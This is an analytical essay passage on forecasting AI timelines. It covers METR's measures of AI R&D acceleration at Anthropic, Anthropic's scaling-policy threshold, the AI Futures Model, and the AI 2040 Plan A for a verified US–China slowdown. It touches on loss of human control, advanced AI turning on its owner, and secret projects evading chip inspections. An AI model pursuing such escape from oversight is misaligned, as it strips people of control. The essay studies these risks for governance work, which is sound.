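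Naam argues that the gap is widening, but this depends heavily on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the two points for each month, with each range represented by its geometric midpoint, gives these horizons:

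| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two points a month are too few to fit a reliable curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, they show how Naam can find very slow growth at 80% success even though the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much more slowly than METR's. In this reading, the agents are learning to do harder tasks much faster than they are becoming reliable on easy ones.

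The gap between benchmarks and real work matters more for some political transitions than for others. Hacking is close to what benchmarks measure, because a break-in either works or fails and an attacker can try many times. A state takeover prompted by cyber capabilities might therefore follow benchmark scores quite closely. Forecasting a transition that depends on AI doing most AI research requires evidence from real research, where someone has to choose what to work on and may not know for months whether the choice was right.

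### Where to put the threshold

A threshold can fail in two ways. In a false alarm, the measure crosses it before the system has the ability in question, and a government may impose costly controls for nothing. In a miss, the system has the ability but the measure stays below the threshold. If a false alarm costs F and a miss costs K, acting is worthwhile once the probability that the system has the ability exceeds

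F / (F + K)

Suppose a government worries about systems with a true horizon of at least 40 hours, and considers missing one nine times as bad as a false alarm. It should then act once there is a 10% chance that a system has reached that horizon. If the measurement error is normally distributed in doublings and as large as GPT-5's, this means acting at a measured horizon of about 25 hours. If the interval is as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, it means acting at about 17 hours. The threshold should therefore be lower when the test is noisier, and companies that tie their safeguards to test results face the same choice.

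This threshold describes what a careful government would do, so a forecaster should not copy it into a timeline model automatically. If officials wait for certainty, the forecaster should set the gate above 40 hours. A forecaster's early and late errors are also closer to equally harmful than a government's. In the earlier example, with a two-year window and a 45% chance of a treaty, opening the gate six months too early raises the estimate to 53%, and opening it six months too late lowers it to 36%.

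Requiring agreement between several measures reduces both kinds of error. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss. If the tests fail independently and the gate opens when any two pass their thresholds, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 3% and the chance of a miss to about 10%. Three coding benchmarks would share most of their weaknesses, so a better combination might be the time horizon, a cybersecurity exercise and a record of success on real work.

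The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another METR measure, this one in dollars. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which AI and human workers achieve the same improvement. Below it, AI is cheaper. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure depends on the size of the improvement, so it lacks the ceiling of a pass-or-fail test. However, the estimates come from a single contest, and the human cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed is very uncertain.

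Since tests may stay useful for only a year or two, a timeline model that runs to 2035 also needs a rule for replacing them. The same AI models should take both the old and new tests so that the modeller can convert the threshold. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 137 to 214 minutes, although GPT-5 had not changed. A gate at three hours would have opened only because of the new tasks. Scaling the threshold by the same ratio would have moved it to about 4.7 hours and kept the gate closed, though a modeller should base the ratio on several AI models.

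The rule should also cover the period when the old test has saturated and no replacement exists. Treating the last reliable score as current would keep the gate closed even if the true value had passed the threshold. A forecaster can instead estimate the probability that it has, and multiply the hazard by that probability. If METR can establish only that a model's horizon is at least 16 hours, and the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that it exceeds the threshold of 40 hours, a hazard of 0.3 a year becomes 0.09. This method works for loss of control, which depends on the true capability. For a treaty, the forecaster has to estimate what officials believe about the capability when the test can no longer measure it.

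## The speed-up of AI research as the measure

Compute, effective compute and evaluations all track how far AI has come. For the last transitions in a scenario, such as a loss of human control or the closing of the window for a treaty, the pace of progress may matter more than the level. A forecaster can't tell from a time horizon of one month how long governments have before it reaches one year. If AI systems speed up their own development, dangerous abilities arrive sooner, but negotiations take as long as before. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each new model also arrives sooner than the last, which leaves developers less time to check that it is safe before it helps to build the next one.

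In the earlier treaty example, doubling the pace of AI progress halved a two-year window and cut the chance of a deal from 45% to 26%. If the pace instead starts at 2x and doubles each time AI makes as much progress as it used to make in two years, the window lasts less than nine months and the chance falls to about 20%. It is an open question whether AI progress speeds up further progress that strongly. METR's *Notes* include a July 2026 summary of an economic model of AI research, used to study whether the acceleration could sustain itself.

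AI-attributable acceleration is the factor by which AI progress exceeds its historical rate because AI systems do part of the research. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of forecasters, a threefold acceleration meant that every year would bring as much improvement as the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5.

### Code, productivity and progress

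Companies more often publish figures about code or staff productivity, which tend to be much larger than the speed-up in AI progress. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day into the company's software as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

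The gain for researchers is smaller than the gain in code because coding is only part of research. If coding takes a share s of researchers' time and AI makes it r times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, research speeds up by

1 / (1 − s + s/r)

If coding is half of the work and becomes eight times as fast, research becomes 1.8 times as fast. Instant coding would only double the speed of research. The share of code that AI writes is even weaker evidence of how much research has sped up. AI could write 90% of a company's code and save almost no time if people spent as long checking the code as they used to spend writing it.

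Self-reported productivity also has problems as a measure. When METR (2026) asked people how much AI had raised the value of their work, they estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. METR staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people misjudged how much AI was helping them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that a third party interview employees instead, ideally ones who understand exactly how the notions of uplift differ.

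Anthropic's automation index measures research more directly. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. People still supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did its part instantly, the formula would give a speed-up of 1.35x, plus whatever Claude adds by assisting with the rest.

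*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The date depends heavily on which curve is used. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches 90% in late 2027, while a logistic curve reaches it in early 2027. A high share would not guarantee a matching speed-up, because the remaining human work could hold up everything else.

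### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to double the pace of progress with AI's help, which Anthropic defines as making two years of baseline progress in one year. Anthropic states in the policy that this is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

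For the second route, Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it would expect without significant AI contributions and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without them. Automation, rather than extra staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. Without this route, the threshold would miss a large acceleration that came before full automation. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking that possibility and for relying on a staff survey that gave little information about the overall risk.

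Anthropic's estimates for 2026 were slightly below the threshold. According to thezvi, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in the September system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5. In the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, it estimated about 1.7x.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration of AI research below a factor of 2, but the private version was less certain. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's verdict that the public report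 "overall understates" the acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

The difference between a speed-up of 1.97x and one of 2x is negligible for a timeline model. A window that would last two years at the old pace is less than a week longer at 1.97x than at 2x. But a step gate at 2x would open at 2x and stay closed at 1.97x, so a smooth gate or a spread of thresholds suits this measure better.

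### METR's investigation

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study of the question. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

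METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as it used to make in two.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that the estimate includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. With those models included, thezvi considers it untenable that growth jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at the old rate. An outsider who saw only the public models could have read the data that way, though thezvi always doubted that reading.

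The result depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4x. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x.

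METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez's summary, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

The 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9x figure because a better type of model can make capability scores accelerate even when people do all the research. Epoch AI earlier found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and linked it to reasoning models.

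The staff polls do little to settle the matter. In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

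A 12-fold gain in productivity could mean only a twofold acceleration, because research also needs compute for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't multiply. If the rate of progress is proportional to staff productivity raised to the power a, and everything else stays fixed, then 12^a = 2 gives a = 0.28. But a is unknown, and an exponent of 0.5 would give a 3.5-fold acceleration. A forecaster who put the poll result straight into a model could therefore get very different answers depending on the exponent assumed.

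Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still contributes mainly by assisting researchers rather than by working autonomously, though METR saw signs that this would change soon. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It has limited confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

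METR also says its main estimate could be too high, either because AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check or because Anthropic's growth before October 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low if further automation speeds up research again. The translation of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* adds that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that AECI has at times understated the growth in real-world effects.

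Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

That judgement deserves some weight partly because METR's team changed its mind after seeing the internal data. The team had thought that diminishing returns and the dependence on compute would make a substantial acceleration unlikely. But METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to combine the redacted evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts might not have agreed even with full access.

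### What has to double

Even someone who accepts METR's figures can't tell whether a 2x gate is open without knowing whether it counts the total speed-up or only the part due to AI. A total speed-up of 2x means progress is 100% faster than the historical rate. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, the speed-up due to AI is 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8x, which is below the gate.

That calculation adds the contributions of AI and other causes, but they may instead multiply. If AI accounted for 80% of a 2x speed-up on a logarithmic scale, it would make research 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as fast, and other causes would make it 1.15 times as fast. On either calculation, a total speed-up of 2x opens a gate on the total but not one on AI-attributable acceleration.

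Another option is to compare today's pace with what it would be today without AI. If the contributions are additive, other causes alone would have produced a pace of 1.2x, so AI makes progress 2/1.2 = 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

The table shows how much this matters. Its last column is calculated from METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9x, assuming that the upper half of the confidence interval is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale and that AI's share is fixed at 80%.

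| What has to reach 2x | Value when the total is 2x | Total speed-up needed | Chance that the gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total speed-up | 2.00 | 2.00 | 40% |
| AI-attributable factor, contributions added | 1.80 | 2.25 | 20% |
| AI-attributable factor, contributions multiplied | 1.74 | 2.38 | 13% |
| Pace with AI relative to today's pace without it | 1.67 | 2.67 | 4% |

If a treaty has a hazard of 0.3 a year when the gate is open, multiplying by these chances gives a current hazard of between 0.12 and about 0.01. With the same data, the choice of definition changes the forecast tenfold. The chances are only as reliable as the 1.9x estimate, and using METR's broader judgement of about 2x would make the chance in the first row roughly even.

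Anthropic's policy mostly supports using the total speed-up. It requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and 80% is more than enough. But one of the policy's comparisons is with the progress Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. A total of 2x falls short if that means today's pace without AI, as in the last row, but is enough if it means a continuation of the old trend.

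Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, now works at METR. In a comment that thezvi quotes, she wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Her conclusion fits the interpretation based on total speed-up, but it also requires judging that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied to METR's report on the day it appeared. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood in relation to its policy.

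He also defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. If he is right about the second point, publishing the evidence for a gate tied to the pace of research could speed that research up. Publishing a chip count or a benchmark score carries little of this risk.

### Observed and expected acceleration

Anthropic first announced its conclusion in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. Zinner, whose newsletter post lists a bot as co-author, traces the changes through three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall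 rate of progress.

The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling. The card assesses one existing model, while the prospectus concerns the company's future progress.

By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The prospectus doesn't name the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. METR saw some of the company's forecasts but could not publish them. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still assessing the data and working out what meeting the threshold implied, and that more reports would follow.

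Using expectations makes sense because observed acceleration is a late signal. Estimating a growth rate requires results from several models over many months. METR's conclusion about the models of 15 July appeared on 5 November, almost four months later. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of historical progress in that time. A gate that waits for the observed pace to double may therefore open after much of the time available to respond has passed.

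The disadvantage is that a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and the company that makes the forecast also decides how to respond to it. Anthropic's planned measures at the threshold include recording all critical AI development work, using AI to watch for threats from staff and AI systems, and testing its models' alignment systematically. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. In a timeline model, meeting the threshold therefore changes what one company does under the existing governance regime. A modeller who wants the threshold to trigger a state takeover or a treaty has to add a separate hazard for the government's response.

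As with other measures, that hazard should start only when officials have a figure they believe, but a deadline for a treaty should depend on the actual pace, including progress on models the public has not seen. If the window is one year and officials take four months to accept that the pace has doubled, the chance of a treaty falls from 26% to 18%.

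## How governance slows the technical track in turn

A gate makes politics depend on technical progress, which politics can also affect. A treaty that caps training, for example, slows growth in the quantity that opened the gate, giving governments more time before the next gate opens. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project uses to forecast when AI will take over AI research, deliberately leaves politics out, but its structure shows where a change in rules would enter the calculation.

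### The AI Futures Model

The model starts with projections of the compute and human staff that the leading AI company puts into software research. Programmers build experiments, compute runs them, and researchers' judgement determines how much the company learns from each one. The results raise algorithmic efficiency, which increases effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI systems get better at coding and at research judgement, so they contribute more to the next round of research.

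This feedback does not necessarily lead to runaway progress, because ideas get harder to find. Doubling the research effort speeds up efficiency gains for a while, but sustaining the faster rate takes more and more effort. Compute for experiments is also limited, so extra coding helps less and less.

The first milestone is the automated coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. The modellers have to decide how much effective compute this takes. They originally did so by extending METR's time-horizon trend to a horizon they judged long enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, explains why they wanted alternatives. Nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would, and forecasters disagree about whether each doubling takes less progress than the last. The modellers therefore added two other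 anchors, AI revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster a company's programmers work with AI.

A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles every d months. The time to the automated coder is then

t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is today's uplift and U is the uplift an automated coder would give. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, used median estimates of 2x for u, 20x for U and five months for d. This gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. Raising U to 32x, the full model's median, adds less than four months. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest after a correction, brings the date forward by more than six. Today's uplift is also in dispute. A METR study measured between 1.04x and 1.2x, though METR thinks its figures are too low because people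 who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2x would delay the milestone to May 2029.

Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three anchors. The three forecasters' medians were further apart, at November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland.

Once AI does the coding, people contribute mainly research judgement. In the model, AI reaches the superhuman AI researcher milestone when its judgement matches that of the best human researchers. Later milestones include top-expert-dominating AI, which beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence.

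The time between these milestones depends largely on whether AI's judgement improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the December 2025 version, with Lifland's median settings, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before if only judgement were improving, so fast progress would still need more compute. In 38% of runs, however, each doubling took less time than the last. In those runs, a compute cap imposed after AI had taken over research would be much less effective.

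### The November 2026 forecasts

METR's report on Anthropic changed the group's forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the report implies an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7x, close to the 1.74x that results if AI's contribution multiplies with other causes. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. He had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. All the forecasters now expect one in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028.

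They compared several methods:

| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's research judgement at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
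| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs with 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The February date deserves the least weight. The group based it only on runs that were very unlikely under its own model. Suppose a forecaster still trusted the August model, gave an acceleration this large a prior probability of 4%, and thought METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The report would then raise the probability only to 25%. Lifland and colleagues instead conclude that the model was wrong, but they have not settled on where. If the model was wrong, its unusual runs are not a reliable guide to what happens next. The date also moves later when the runs have to match an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026 as well.

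The other methods agree more closely, but most of them rely on recent data from Anthropic and would share any error in it. Only the filtered model allows for automation speeding up research further, so the simpler methods might forecast progress that is too slow. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling could contain mistakes.

### What the no-slowdown condition removes

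A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown covers only the technical side of when an AI system will be built. The actual date also depends on how society responds, and society is more likely to respond if progress is fast.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI progress is fast enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody intervenes. If progress is that fast, alarming new systems lead to a 40% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay the milestone past 2027. If progress is slower, the chance of a slowdown is only 5%. The probability that the milestone arrives in 2027 is then the 60% chance of fast progress times the 60% chance of no slowdown in that case, or 36%. The overall chance of a slowdown is 26%, so a forecaster who treated it as independent of technical progress would get 0.6 × 0.74, or about 44%.

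The condition of no slowdown is easy to misread because it can mean two things. In this example, the chance of the milestone is 60% if everyone is free to go at full speed. Among the futures in which no slowdown happens, it is 49%, because futures with slow progress are more likely to avoid a slowdown. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts use the first meaning, since they are conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible. A modeller can therefore use them as the capability track and add a hazard of a slowdown, as long as the hazard rises with the speed of progress.

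The word "substantial" also needs a definition, because policies could range from a two-week pause at one company, which would barely change a forecast for 2027, to a two-year halt across the industry, which would invalidate it. A policy could count as substantial if it at least halves the growth of the leading developer's effective compute, measured in doublings per year, for six months or more.

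Publishing the forecast may also help make the condition false. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align such a system, or make it reliably pursue what people intend. If governments took this advice and no superhuman AI researcher appeared in 2027, the missed date would not show the technical forecast was wrong.

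### A slower pace and a longer window

In the two-gate example, a treaty has a hazard of 0.3 a year during the two years between the gates, which gives a 45% chance of one in time. If new rules halve the pace of progress from the first gate onward, the same technical distance takes four years:

P = 1 − exp(−0.3 × 4) = 70%

If the rules take a year to arrive, they slow only the second half of the progress between the two gates. The window is then three years, and the chance of a treaty before the second gate is 59%. A modeller can also treat the start of the slowdown as uncertain. If the slowdown has a hazard of 0.5 a year from the first gate, the chance of a treaty in time is 55%.

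These figures depend on governments staying as willing to negotiate when progress slows, but slower progress might make them less worried. If halving the pace also halved the hazard rate of a treaty, the chance of an agreement would return to 45%, the same as without the slowdown. The slowdown might still be worthwhile, since safety researchers would have two more years to work.

Freezing compute gives more variable results because efficiency can keep growing. The next table returns to the gate at 1,000 times today's effective compute.

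| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Years to the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3x | 2.6 |
| None | 3x | 6.3 |
| None | 1.5x | 17 |
| None | 9x | 3.1 |

The 1.5x row represents a world in which researchers need growing amounts of compute to improve their methods, and the freeze deprives them of it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this dependence in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, where investment in compute also produces better algorithms. Time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, from which they derive that the growth of time horizons must be proportional to the growth of compute. If compute doubled half as often, time horizons would too.

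Taken literally, this implies that a permanent freeze would eventually stop progress. For example, suppose efficiency is growing 3x a year when the freeze begins, but the number of doublings per year halves every two years. Efficiency would level off at about 24 times its starting value, so the 1,000-fold gate would never open.

The 9x row describes the opposite case, in which AI systems do enough of the research to double the pace of efficiency gains. In that case, the freeze delays the gate by only about seven months. Whitfill and colleagues' model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps accelerating its own development without more compute, whereas the AI Futures Model produces something close to it in a large minority of runs. The effect of a compute freeze therefore depends on which model is right, and on whether the freeze comes before or after AI takes over research.

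### Branches in AI 2027

Scenario writers can show the effect of a political decision by writing a separate ending for each choice. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows one leading company towards superintelligence until a committee must decide whether to continue or slow down, then gives a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The writers finished one ending first and later added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises.

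A timeline model would treat the committee's choice as a change of regime that becomes possible at a given capability and alters the pace of everything after it. The two endings show what might follow from each option, but a forecaster would still have to estimate how likely the committee is to choose either one, and whether such a committee would exist.

### How AI 2040 slows progress

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, has a much longer slowdown, in which a verified agreement between the US and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents the adoption of the plan as a recommendation and the effects that follow as predictions. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, an article from the Japanese technology press, gives these stages:

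| Period | Limits on AI |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China stop developing new models but keep using existing ones |
| By 2030 | Most of the world's countries form a consortium to manage AI development |
| 2030–2035 | Capabilities stay at or below the level of top human experts while use expands |
| 2035–2039 | The ceiling stays in place while researchers work on alignment |
| From 2040 | The consortium relaxes the limits, provided that researchers have confirmed it is safe |

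The plan is meant to prevent AI from improving itself in a runaway loop. Developers may use AI in research, but only under a capability ceiling that the US and China raise together. The consortium also tries to make progress depend mainly on larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because inspectors can see hardware more easily than ideas. Companies must publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, but conversations with customers stay private.

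Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, describes how inspectors would check compliance. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories can make them. They find existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. The chips then go to licensed sites with monitoring equipment and inspectors from the other country. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet and would take one or two years to develop.

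According to an interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries could see what those companies were doing.

Three dangers of going too slowly set the pace of the plan, according to Astral Codex Ten. The agreement may collapse, as arms control treaties often do. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and the START treaties between the US and Russia held for decades before they lapsed in 2026. A secret project might use chips that inspectors never found. Better chips and algorithms may also make it possible to train dangerous systems on academic equipment, and inspectors could not then find them all.

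The project's estimate of the first danger amounts to a hazard of about 6.5% a year, so an agreement that had to stay intact for 20 years would have only a 27% chance of doing so. But according to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan allows the pause to continue past its timetable for as long as alignment remains unsolved. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research, but hopes that expert-level AI could finish it in a few years.

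A permanent halt, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, would avoid the risk of relying on such systems. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* gives the two main reasons for preferring a temporary halt: a permanent one would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and the longer it lasted, the more likely someone would be to build superintelligence in secret. The project still considers Plan S a serious option that might even be better.

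### Would the agreement last?

Friedman argues that Plan A avoids the hardest part of the negotiation. Under the plan, China would gain access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. These concessions would make the deal attractive to China but probably unacceptable to the United States. China would probably reject a deal that preserved the American lead, because it would regard such a deal as containment.

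The plan's supporters explain why China would accept a deal better than they explain why the US would. Astral Codex Ten points out that China is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. Kokotajlo argues that the US, as the leader, has its own reasons to stop. He thinks that advanced AI, unlike nuclear weapons, would more likely than not turn on its owner under current conditions, and that a president or chief executive who controlled it could end American democracy. This explains why a deal could be in the country's interest, but it doesn't show that an American government would see it that way. The scenario assumes that the US makes only good choices.

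Semafor's *View* likewise compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders put aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo responded that his group had aimed for careful analysis, not persuasion, and hoped that others would turn it into a more compelling plan. His group is not optimistic about the plan's chances. Rodriguez and Cox report that the writers put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, somewhat above the 3–15% that Friedman reports. Over a one-year window, 5–20% corresponds to a hazard of 0.05 to 0.22 a year, still below the 0.3 in the treaty example.

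Kokotajlo also now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so slowing American frontier development would slow them too. In a timeline model, domestic regulation would be a separate regime that slows both countries and leaves more time for a treaty.

A reader who replied to the AI Futures Project's announcement noted that even after signing an agreement, each government can gain power by building AI beyond the agreed limit, however dangerous both consider it. Greater fear might lead them to agree on a lower limit, but each would still be tempted to exceed it. Another reader answered that countries sometimes honour agreements even when they would gain by cheating. Verification is more dependable, since cheating brings less benefit if the other side finds out quickly, but officials would still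 have to decide whether an odd reading was an accounting error or a secret project.

Algorithms are harder to monitor than chips. One critic in the same discussion imagines a company publishing a technique that seems to make its models more pleasant to use. Regulators take months to realise that it also makes the models more capable and possibly less safe, and by then companies in other countries have copied it. Government leaders, busy with wars and elections, don't want a confrontation over a small change in a test score. The critic doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and would rather have them dismantle the factories and machines that make advanced chips.

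One of the plan's writers replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. The drawback is that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be worth far more in a world with almost no other computing power. The critic thinks spies would probably discover such a project and other countries would then bomb it.

The plan predicts that publishing all research would partly slow progress, even though it might also speed it up, because companies that cannot keep discoveries to themselves have less reason to look for them. Academic science is a counterexample, since researchers compete to publish. In the discussion, a podcast host reports that Romeo Dean, one of the plan's writers, found this point compelling and agreed that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. Another reader wants to go further and make it a crime to share certain ideas. One of the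 plan's writers replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he would consider it if there were enough political support.

### How a slowdown can backfire

Developers who expect a limit may speed up the work it is meant to restrain. Under Plan A's initial pause, existing models stay in use but developers cannot train new ones. A company that expected the pause would have a strong reason to finish its current training run first. If the prospect of a treaty made developers go 1.5 times as fast throughout the two-year window, the window would shrink to 16 months and the chance of a treaty would fall from 45% to 33%. A sudden agreement would give developers less time to rush, and rules that also covered recently trained models would give them less reason to.

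Secret projects become more valuable once everyone else slows down. If a single project controls a hidden 1.5% of the world's chips and efficiency grows 3x a year, it could reach the effective compute that the world's whole stock had at the start in 3.8 years. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In this simple calculation, catching up would take at least a decade only if efficiency grew by no more than about 1.5x a year. The comparison is rough, because a small project also runs fewer experiments and its chips wear out. But the hidden project could read all the published research, so the plan's safety margin depends on whether regulators can slow the improvement of algorithms. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists covert projects among the subjects that need more research.

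Compute also accumulates during a pause. Tom Davidson calls it "dry tinder", because developers could quickly turn it to dangerous research if the rules collapsed. Kokotajlo accepts the problem and says that developers who resumed the race might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they stopped. If the total stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, it would grow tenfold in about two and a half years and a hundredfold in about five.

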